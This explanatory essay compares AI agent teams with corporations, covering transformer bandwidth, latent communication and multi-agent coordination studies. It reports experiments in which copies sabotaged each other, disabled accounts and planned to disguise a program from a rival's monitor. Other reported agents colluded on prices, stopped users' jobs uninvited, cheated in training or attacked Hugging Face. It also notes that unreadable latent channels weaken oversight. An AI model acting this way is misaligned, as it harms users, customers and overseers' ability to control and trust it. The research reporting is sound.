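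Evans and colleagues also have evidence from inside AI models. Two of them worked on a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning often read like a debate between several points of view, with questions and corrections, and strengthening this conversational style made the answers more accurate. Other models moved towards the same style when their training rewarded only correct answers.

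This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but not that reasoning needs a society. The debate takes place within one model, and every "participant" has access to everything the others have written, so no one forgets to mention a fact, as members of a hiring committee do. One could equally describe the model as a single mind that gets the benefits of a group without the usual drawbacks.

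Evans and colleagues also describe agents that split into copies, give the copies different parts of a problem and then recombine the results. Arbital lists cooperative copies among an AI's advantages over a corporation, so the two sides agree on this point more than they appear to. They differ mainly over who will own the agents and whether the agents will share a goal. Evans and colleagues expect many owners and many goals, but this is a forecast about politics and markets, and it doesn't limit what one owner with enough computers could do.

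### How much comfort is the record of corporations?

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts that corporations and future AI systems, like evolution and electoral politics, push hard towards one result and neglect the rest of what people value. But resembling something familiar doesn't make AI harmless or impossible. Alexander points out that stars resemble fusion power plants, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one.

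Several of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang had been writing about capitalism. Chiang's later remarks support this reading. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. Chiang also doubts that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely. Alexander's reply therefore answers anyone who uses the analogy to dismiss AI risk, but it does not answer the complaint about corporations. As another reader noted, it also gives no direct reason to expect dangerous AI. Alexander had set out those reasons elsewhere.

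Arbital argues that corporations haven't been worse because people run them. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their directors and employees would have refused to do something that killed everyone, themselves included. Managers also bear the risks of a crime personally, while the company collects most of the gain. The AI in Arbital's comparison lacks these restraints, but only because it is a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The comparison shows how much harm such a goal could do, but not whether a real AI would have one.

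Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that a corporation employs a small part of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and it has no obvious way of becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Developers, however, can keep building more capable AI systems. Arbital similarly notes that a company can't redesign its executives' brains.

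Every corporation so far has been limited by its reliance on human staff. A company that replaced its employees with AI agents could upgrade all of them whenever a better model came out, and it would have few people left to refuse an order. The record of past corporations is therefore a poor guide to AI-staffed companies, which are the ones that would matter most.

Considering only corporations also makes the record of human organisations look more reassuring than it is. Governments are more powerful, and some have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity.

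### Does an AI have to be better at everything?

Arbital distinguishes corporations from superintelligences partly by their efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A builder whose projects always cost 30 per cent more than the quote fails this test, because you can add the 30 per cent yourself. An agent is instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it has chosen. Arbital says corporations fail both tests. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and share prices often fall as soon as a company does something foolish.

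Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that very little depends on this threshold. In his view, an AI that passed both tests in every field would certainly be superintelligent, but an AI could transform the economy, or become dangerous, long before that. He also thought that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation than an idealised human. A defender of the concept replied that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, that market prices and game-playing programs already come close to it in narrow fields, and that it helps to distinguish a superintelligence from weaker things such as corporations.

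Christiano's argument is the stronger one about risk. An AI that can break into any bank's computers is dangerous even if its sales forecasts are always too high. Corporations' inefficiency shows that they are not superintelligent in the fullest sense, but it does not establish how much more capable than corporations an AI would have to be before they could no longer keep it in check.

### What the dispute turns on

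Most of what remains is a set of empirical questions.

1. How much important work resists division? If nearly all of it comes apart into pieces that someone can check separately, as aircraft design does, one big brain has little advantage over a good organisation. If the decisive parts are more like Go, it has a large one.
2. Does AI keep getting better at that work as developers add computing power? Better average ideas would take it beyond what any human group could reach, while a larger number of similar ideas would bring the diminishing returns in Miles's simulation.
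3. How much do copies of an AI lose when they work together, and do they really share a goal? If they lose as much as human researchers seem to, a thousand copies are much like a human organisation with faster staff. If they lose almost nothing, they have an advantage that no human organisation of that size comes close to.
4. How much of the advantage is left when the organisations on the other side use AI as well? Miles assumed for simplicity that corporations don't use AI, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. In 2026 they do.

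## How much information can pass within an AI system, between its copies and between people?

Arbital's case for "one BIG brain" depends on bandwidth, which is how much information can pass between two parts of a system in a given time. Copies of a model usually exchange text, much as people in a firm do, so a team of copies may be more like a firm than like a single large model.

### Inside a transformer

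Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, often more than a hundred in the largest models, and it processes text like this:

1. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The length of the list is called the model's width.
2. The first layer calculates an adjustment to the list and adds it. The next layer does the same to the result, and so on up the stack. Engineers call the numbers at any point in this process activations.
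3. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer calculates a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then adds in a mixture of their values that gives the best matches the most weight.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again from the bottom.

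In the sentence "Maria gave Tom her umbrella because he was wet", attention lets a layer processing "he" use what the layers below computed about "Tom". The model stores attention's keys and values in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

Suppose a model has a width of 8,192 and stores each number in 16 bits. Each layer then passes 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits per token to the next. If the vocabulary contains 200,000 tokens, a token of text carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so the channel between layers has about 7,400 times the capacity.

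Both figures are capacities, so they don't measure how much information the model uses. Many of the 8,192 numbers overlap in what they represent, and small changes in them often make no difference to the output. English text also carries far less than 17.6 bits per token, because much of it is predictable.

Even a single model has a narrow channel inside it. Each layer's attention can use only what lower layers have computed about earlier tokens, so information cannot pass directly from higher layers to lower ones. A result computed in the last layer can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard problem therefore sends results back to its lower layers at no more than 17.6 bits per token.

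### Text between copies

Text carries little information between copies too, but they write and read it much faster than people do. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed an exchange between two very small models on one chip. The first took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message. The second read 332 tokens, including that message, in 0.032 seconds.

If a token averages four characters and each character carries about one bit, the first model wrote about 240 bits per second and the second read about 40,000. People speak at no more than about 39 bits per second and read at a similar rate, so the first model wrote at least about six times as fast as people speak, and the second read roughly 1,000 times as fast as people read.

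At those speeds, one model could read everything that 170 others were writing, which no manager could do with 170 employees. But it couldn't keep this up for long, because the 170 writers would fill a context window of a million tokens in about a minute and a half. The numbers would differ for a larger model, but its window would still fill quickly.

Copies of the same model also don't need to explain to each other what they have read. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the activations a model computes while reading depend only on its weights and the text, so a second copy that reads the same documents computes the same activations. Forwarding the documents therefore passes on everything the first copy got from them. Text becomes a bottleneck when the full record is too long for the receiver's context window, or takes too much compute to read again, and the sender has to decide what to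 leave out.

### Passing activations instead of words

According to Deng, Liu and Zhu's *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in deployed systems still communicate in text because it is the only form every model can use. Researchers have been testing more direct channels. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes pausing one model partway through its layers, combining its activations with another model's, and letting it continue. This improved results by up to 27 per cent compared with communicating in text, and used less than a quarter of the computation.

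Fu and colleagues instead passed on the KV cache, using a small network they had trained to translate one model's cache into a form another could use. The receiving model's accuracy was about 3 to 5 per cent higher than with text, and it answered 2.5 times as fast on average. In the timed exchange, the total time fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.45, mainly because the first model no longer had to write anything.

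*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used four copies of one model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each copy avoided the token bottleneck by feeding its last-layer activations back in as input, then passed its whole cache to the next copy. Only the solver wrote text. The system was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than single models and teams that used text, wrote 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast.

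Zou and colleagues calculated that one such step in their largest model could in theory replace 471 tokens. The measured gains are far smaller, and two later studies suggest that some of the improvement in accuracy didn't come from communication.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing the sender's message with one about a different problem. Adding the direct channel raised a small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 15 percentage points with the original message, and by 8.3 points with the replacement. More than half the improvement therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem.

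Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared two situations. In the first, only the sender saw a list matching four invented names to four code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The receiver was correct every time with the right cache, and about 24 per cent of the time with a cache from an irrelevant list, which is about what guessing would give. In the second, the receiver had ordinary test questions that it could have solved alone. Swapping in the wrong cache changed its accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for this kind of team. When Cheng and colleagues gave the private-list test to the system built by Fu and colleagues, they found no sign that the specific facts got through.

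Caches can therefore carry facts that the receiver lacks, but so can text. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which the direct channel matched text but never beat it. There is good evidence that direct communication is faster and uses less compute, but only weak evidence that it produces better answers. Most of these experiments used small models and left their weights unchanged, so a developer who trained large models to communicate this way might see much larger benefits.

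Sending information through a direct channel can take far more data than sending it as text. Suppose the model with a width of 8,192 has 80 layers and caches 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. A 10,000-token document then has a cache of about 3.3 gigabytes, while its text takes up about 40 kilobytes.

The models also have to be compatible. Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a translator, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. In *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), Rossi, Raghunath and Wu made a 13-megabyte translator that could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte one from Fu and colleagues. When the two models had read different things, it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. But when Deng and colleagues tried to share internal states between models from different families, the receiver did no better than if it had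 received nothing.

People can't read these messages either, which makes a team of agents harder to supervise. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as losing a service that a shared language provides to bystanders. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such methods, recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work, and direct channels for intermediate signals between closely linked agents.

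### What copies share, and what they don't

Copies of a model start with identical knowledge, and an operator can also copy an agent partway through a job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will". If an agent has just read a thousand pages of case files, its operator can make ten copies that have all read them, whereas a law firm would have to pay ten people to do the reading.

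Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern neural networks possible, has argued since 2023 that copies have an even larger advantage in learning. During training, a developer can give a thousand copies of a model a thousand different batches of text. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list showing how to adjust every weight to do better on its batch. The computers average the gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from what all thousand have read.

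For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient stored at 16 bits per weight is 16 trillion bits long, which would take about 13,000 years to convey at the speed of human speech. The gradient carries less useful information than its size suggests, since much of it is noise or repeats what other copies have found. People can't share learning this way because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to explain or demonstrate, and the student has to work out what to change.

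Hinton's argument holds for training, but it applies much less to agents at work. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so if a thousand agents work on different parts of a project, what each one learns stays in its own context until it shares it with the others. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such a team to a network of separate computers. Each agent has only part of the information and relies on messages for the rest, so it may act on outdated information or overwrite another agent's work.

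A developer could train the next version of the model on records of what all thousand agents did. That would make the next project easier, but it wouldn't help the agents coordinate on the current one.

### When each agent has only some of the facts

Anthropic tested how well copies pool what they know. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. As in the problems Stasser and Titus gave to human groups, the facts that every member knew favoured the wrong option.

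Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups of other Claude models chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same pattern in 15 models from several companies. One of their 65 problems is about where to go in an emergency. One agent knows that a river has nearly reached the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. On average, groups got 30.1 per cent of the problems right, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7 per cent. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1 per cent.

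Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to people. Human groups were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, and people who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 23.3 per cent of the time after discussion and 73.3 per cent with all the facts from the start. The model was better than people at solving the problems but worse at pooling the information.

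The missing facts would fit in a few sentences, so bandwidth can't explain these failures. The agents didn't recognise that they had information the others lacked, and they settled on an answer too early. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 groups went from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent correct when every agent had to share all its information at the start. The groups reached 80 per cent under a less drastic rule. For two rounds, each agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

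This kind of loss is therefore fairly easy to fix when there are only a few facts, but much harder when there is a lot of information and all of it matters. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 calculation tasks among 2 to 100 agents. The best of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9 per cent. On simple tasks such as finding the largest number, it still succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time with 100 agents. On tasks such as sorting, where any agent's data can affect the whole answer, success fell to zero with 50 or more agents.

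In Silo-Bench, Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents had usually gathered enough information but failed to combine it, whereas Li and colleagues found that agents failed to share information. The evidence for the Silo-Bench conclusion is indirect, because it comes from a score for how close each answer was to the truth, which doesn't show what facts an agent had received.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separated the possible causes more carefully, and found that communication can fail in at least three ways:

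- The message may leave out what matters. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only a 50 per cent chance that they match, the reports are useless, but naming the connectors settles the question. On a set of similar problems, exchanging probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and exchanging the facts gave 60.
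- The sender may not know which facts the receiver needs. When one agent had to look up an entry in another's table, and messages were limited to 64 tokens, asking for the entry first gave 100 correct answers out of 100. Sending as much of the table as would fit gave 74.
- The receiver may misuse a complete message. Chu and Shen compressed a table of 1,024 entries into fewer than 256 tokens and delivered all of it, but the receiving model still got 3 of 25 questions wrong. It got all 25 right when they let it write up to eight times as much reasoning before answering.

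A wider channel would help most with the second problem, since the sender could pass on the whole table without choosing what to include, but it would not help a receiver that needs more time to think.

### Limits inside a single system

Putting all the facts into one context avoids these losses, but this becomes harder as the context grows. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the number of tokens as the number of possible pairs of people grows with the size of an organisation. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in every layer. Some developers reduce the computation by restricting some layers to nearby or selected tokens, but the model may then miss connections between distant ones.

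A model may also make poor use of text that does fit in its context. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers divide work among agents partly because models couldn't handle the same number of tokens in one context. For instance, similar passages of code could confuse them. This judgement was about the models of August 2025, and later ones may do better. Epoch AI also points out that a single context can be wasteful, because a model that does five unrelated tasks in a row still carries the cache from the first four when it reaches the fifth.

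Hardware also limits how fast information can move within an AI system. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers spread the weights over many chips and send activations between them for every token. An H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can read its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second. It can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with other chips in the same server, but typically only about 50 with chips elsewhere in the data centre. A large model is therefore a bit like an organisation with many offices, because nearby parts can communicate much faster than distant ones. But even the slowest of these links carries about ten billion times as many bits per second as speech.

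Distance causes delay however much data the link can carry. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If a model had 100 layers and alternate layers ran in two data centres that far apart, data would spend about half a second in transit during each pass through the model.

These delays, called latency, matter most in very large training runs. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must happen in order. Within each step, the computation must also go through the layers one after another, with chips exchanging results as it does. Adding chips lets each step process more text, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model little.

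In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run could get before data movement seriously limited it. They found that a three-month run would start to use its chips much less efficiently above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Above about 10³¹ operations, a run would be infeasible even at low efficiency. Both limits could be higher if developers found a way to process more text per step or built models with fewer, wider layers.

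These limits apply to training a single model. They don't restrict how many copies of the finished model can run at once, although the copies would still have to coordinate, mostly through text.

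## Do copies of one model work towards a common goal?

People coordinate more easily when they all want the same result, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI workers to have this advantage. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a Google staffed entirely by AI systems that can do anything a person can. The company makes a million copies of its best engineers and replaces all 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" plans the company's strategy, sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel thinks the computing budget for this mega-Sundar could reasonably reach $100 billion a year.

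Patel is only 25 per cent sure that AI firms will look roughly like this. The prediction combines claims about copying, oversight and motives, some of which are much better supported than others.

The claim that AI models can be copied is the safest, since developers already copy them. Patel adds that a firm could copy whole teams, so copies of a group of engineers that had worked well together could start on a thousand projects at once.

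The claim about oversight is partly right. A human chief executive can't follow the work of 200,000 people, and Patel argues that only the number of chips would limit how much an AI chief executive could follow. If each worker wrote 10,000 tokens a day, reading all 2 billion tokens would cost $16,000 a day at $8 per million input tokens, the list price of Anthropic's best public model. But a context window of a million tokens holds only a day's work from 100 people, so the job would take 2,000 copies. Each worker's output would be read in full, but no single copy would read everyone's, so the copies would have to tell one another what mattered.

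Patel writes that a firm staffed by AI copies would have no principal-agent problem, a conflict of interest like that between a manager and a firm's owners. Patel mostly assumes that AI workers would be free of this conflict, but that doesn't follow from their being copies.

### The same weights, different aims

Two copies of a chess program can play each other, and each will try to win, even though both judge positions in the same way. Copies of a language model can also work towards opposing goals. Their shared weights determine how they respond to a given context, but the context can differ between copies, since it includes the model's instructions, its user's details and everything that has happened so far. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to haggle over a house, one copy will push the price down and the other will push it up, because both have the same disposition to help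 their own user.

Copies given identical instructions can still conflict if the instructions contain a word like "my". "Finish my task by noon" gives each of a hundred copies a different goal, and these goals conflict if the copies share a computer that can finish only ten tasks by noon. "Make this company as profitable as possible" gives every copy the same goal. Patel's firm needs goals of the second kind, and it needs copies that keep them in mind while working on narrower tasks.

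People sometimes want copies to have separate goals. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra* (2026) describes Project Deal, an Anthropic trial in which 69 employees each had an agent buy and sell used goods for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Pathways AI calls a swarm of agents multi-principal if several users give it instructions. Such a swarm isn't a single integrated system, however similar its members are.

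Models don't normally regard their copies as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told each of five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same self. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, none of which described wanting anything. The share of yes answers rose to 70 per cent for models that had learned to identify with their weights and 80 per cent for those that identified with their goal, but was zero for those that identified with a single running process.

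The models that identified with their goal also approved 95 per cent of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy, against 47 per cent before the training. This suggests that developers can influence how much copies identify with one another. However, the models were answering questions about imagined situations, so the results don't show how well copies would share real work.

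### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic tested what copies do when their instructions are incompatible. Researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite a program on a shared server in another programming language, but gave each copy a different language and didn't mention the others. They ran the test 120 times for each model and observed each run for four hours.

Every model tested soon treated the other copies as saboteurs and began sabotaging them in return. Agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs. One Opus 4.6 agent working in Rust planned to disguise its program as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

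The models differed more in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement. But the Mythos models often locked other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to settle the matter, as sensible employees would. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for rules that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

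In theory, copies of one model may do better in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who know they reason identically should cooperate, because they will make the same choice. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly, with a chance to talk, they did all choose the same strategy, but they all betrayed one another at the same moment and their total reward collapsed.

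Agents cooperated much better in a pricing game. Three to eight of them ran competing businesses with identical costs, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Each agent gained from this at the customers' expense, so their cooperation doesn't show that they shared a goal.

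### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Copies can also fail at a goal their operator has given the whole team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that teams of agents can act in misaligned ways even when developers have trained each agent to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

Researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, whose members were all copies of the same model, a manager divided the work into eight parts and eight programmers wrote one part each. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch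 at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and sending everyone else home at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose which target to miss.

Teams caught a smaller share of patients' cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 percentage points, over about 30 runs of each setup. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams hadn't necessarily written worse programs, but they had made a different trade-off from the one the same model made when it did the whole job alone.

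The pattern changed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models did 12 to 17 points worse in teams. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this in people in 1968. Agents in teams were less likely than a lone agent to run the finished program on real patient records, and less likely to try to fix it when they did run it and saw that it sent sick patients home. Unlike Ringelmann's rope-pullers, who pulled less hard in groups, these agents did their assigned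 parts, but none had been assigned responsibility for the whole task.

A statistical comparison supports this explanation. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after controlling for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The AI model that labelled these behaviours had to support each label with a quotation, but it had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

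Neither group chats nor code reviews reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. All the tests used Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently.

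### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents whose users compete for something. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The comparison covers 77 scenarios and up to five models.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers needed computing jobs finished overnight on a shared budget that couldn't cover all of them. Opus 5 as coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

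Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about 4 to 7 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a group of agents can do well without respecting other users.

Another set of scenarios took place in a fully booked clinic, where finding room for an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When each patient's information arrived in several separate calls, Opus 5 succeeded 85 per cent of the time as coordinator and 70 per cent as a team. In 80 per cent of the cases the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message each other and had to rely on shared notes.

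The coordinator has two advantages. It doesn't favour one user over another, and it has every request in one context. The experiments don't separate the effects of the two, but the results of the remedies suggest that having agents serve different users was only part of the problem. Three extra instructions to the clinic agents, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, although each agent still had its own patient. The coordinator scored 84.3 per cent without those instructions.

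For the computing budget, the best remedy was a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams with this lead beat the coordinator when they served four or eight users. A company can appoint a lead for its own agents, but when strangers' agents meet on a booking site, there may be nobody who can appoint one.

### Training agents to work together

Developers improve a model's reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that always practises alone never learns to divide work or use messages from other agents. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said this was why earlier reasoning models worked poorly with others. Messages from other agents disrupted their work, and they seemed inclined to work alone. OpenAI now trains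 some models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared objectives. Brown called such cooperation "a very difficult thing to train".

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 helpers, and that the later K2.6 could direct 300. At first, Moonshot rewarded the lead agent for running helpers in parallel and for the subtasks they finished, as well as for the final result. It then phased out the first two rewards. Running many helpers doesn't always save much time. In tests for *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept more helpers busy at once than any other model, but its speed-up was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

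Epoch AI predicted this kind of training in August 2025. At the time, developers often wrote the agents' roles by hand and specified how many helpers a lead agent should create. Epoch AI expected them to switch to models that had learned to decide for themselves how to assign roles, how many helpers to create, how to divide tasks and how to settle conflicts. It was much less certain about agents from different companies with competing interests.

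The main forecast has held up well. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to take years to work out how to organise AI agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, he says he was wrong because models have learned to organise work themselves.

Copies of one model can work well together without pursuing their operator's goal. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working towards a common goal that wasn't OpenAI's. Pathways AI describes 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a message board, where some became leaders because of the information they had found. Understanding AI reports that agents formed teams unprompted and that some made sacrifices for what they called the "collective".

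### Which incentive problems disappear?

The soundest part of Patel's argument about motives is that an AI workforce avoids the conflicts that arise because employees have lives outside the firm. An agent doesn't negotiate a salary, have a family to go home to, or enjoy a nicer office at the owners' expense. Its operator can replace it at any time and can read everything it sends, as long as it communicates in text.

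Other problems of human organisations recur among AI agents, but for different reasons. Srinivasan's agents neglected the overall task because they kept to their instructions, but the patients were no better off than if the agents had been lazy. Training can go wrong in the same way as badly designed bonuses, because developers can reward only what they can measure. According to Import AI (2026), when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems, some learned to cheat and the cheating suddenly spread through the group, while other agents tried to counter it.

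Patel expects the conflict between a firm's managers and its shareholders to get worse when the managers are AIs. The AIs would have complete information about the business while the shareholders had almost none, so shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the firm was serving them.

Copies also make the same mistakes as each other far more often than people do. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game project at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. When agents shared a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117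 jobs.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when copies check each other's work. A company can hire an outside auditor who doesn't have its accountant's blind spots, but if both are copies of one model, an error that gets past the accountant is more likely to get past the auditor too. Agreement among ten copies can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people. An operator can reduce this risk by mixing models from different developers, but then loses some of the benefits of using copies, such as sharing caches without having to translate them between models.

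## How much capability does more computing power buy?

A developer who wants more from an AI system can use computing power to run more copies, train a better model, or run the existing one for longer. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training to sending an employee through school and university. He compared running a model for longer to giving the employee more time to write a report.

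Extra computing power might mainly let an AI system make more attempts at a problem, which would put its developer in much the same position as a firm that hires more staff. It might instead make each attempt better, which firms can barely do with people.

### Training and prediction error

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss:

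loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell steadily as compute grew:

loss = constant / compute^0.05

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute, a figure Ord highlights in the 80,000 Hours interview. The relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but Ord considers it a bad one because a second halving would take another millionfold increase.

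Kaplan's formula has no floor, although some of the loss is unavoidable. No model can know whether a stranger's next word will be "tea" or "coffee". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that includes a floor. They used it to design a model called Chinchilla, so it became known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, write it as

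loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and for a given amount of compute the best plan is to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate.

Hoffmann's published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe the models and data of 2022, so the calculation below applies to models of that time and is not a forecast for current ones. It compares Chinchilla with a model trained with a hundred times as much compute.

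| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

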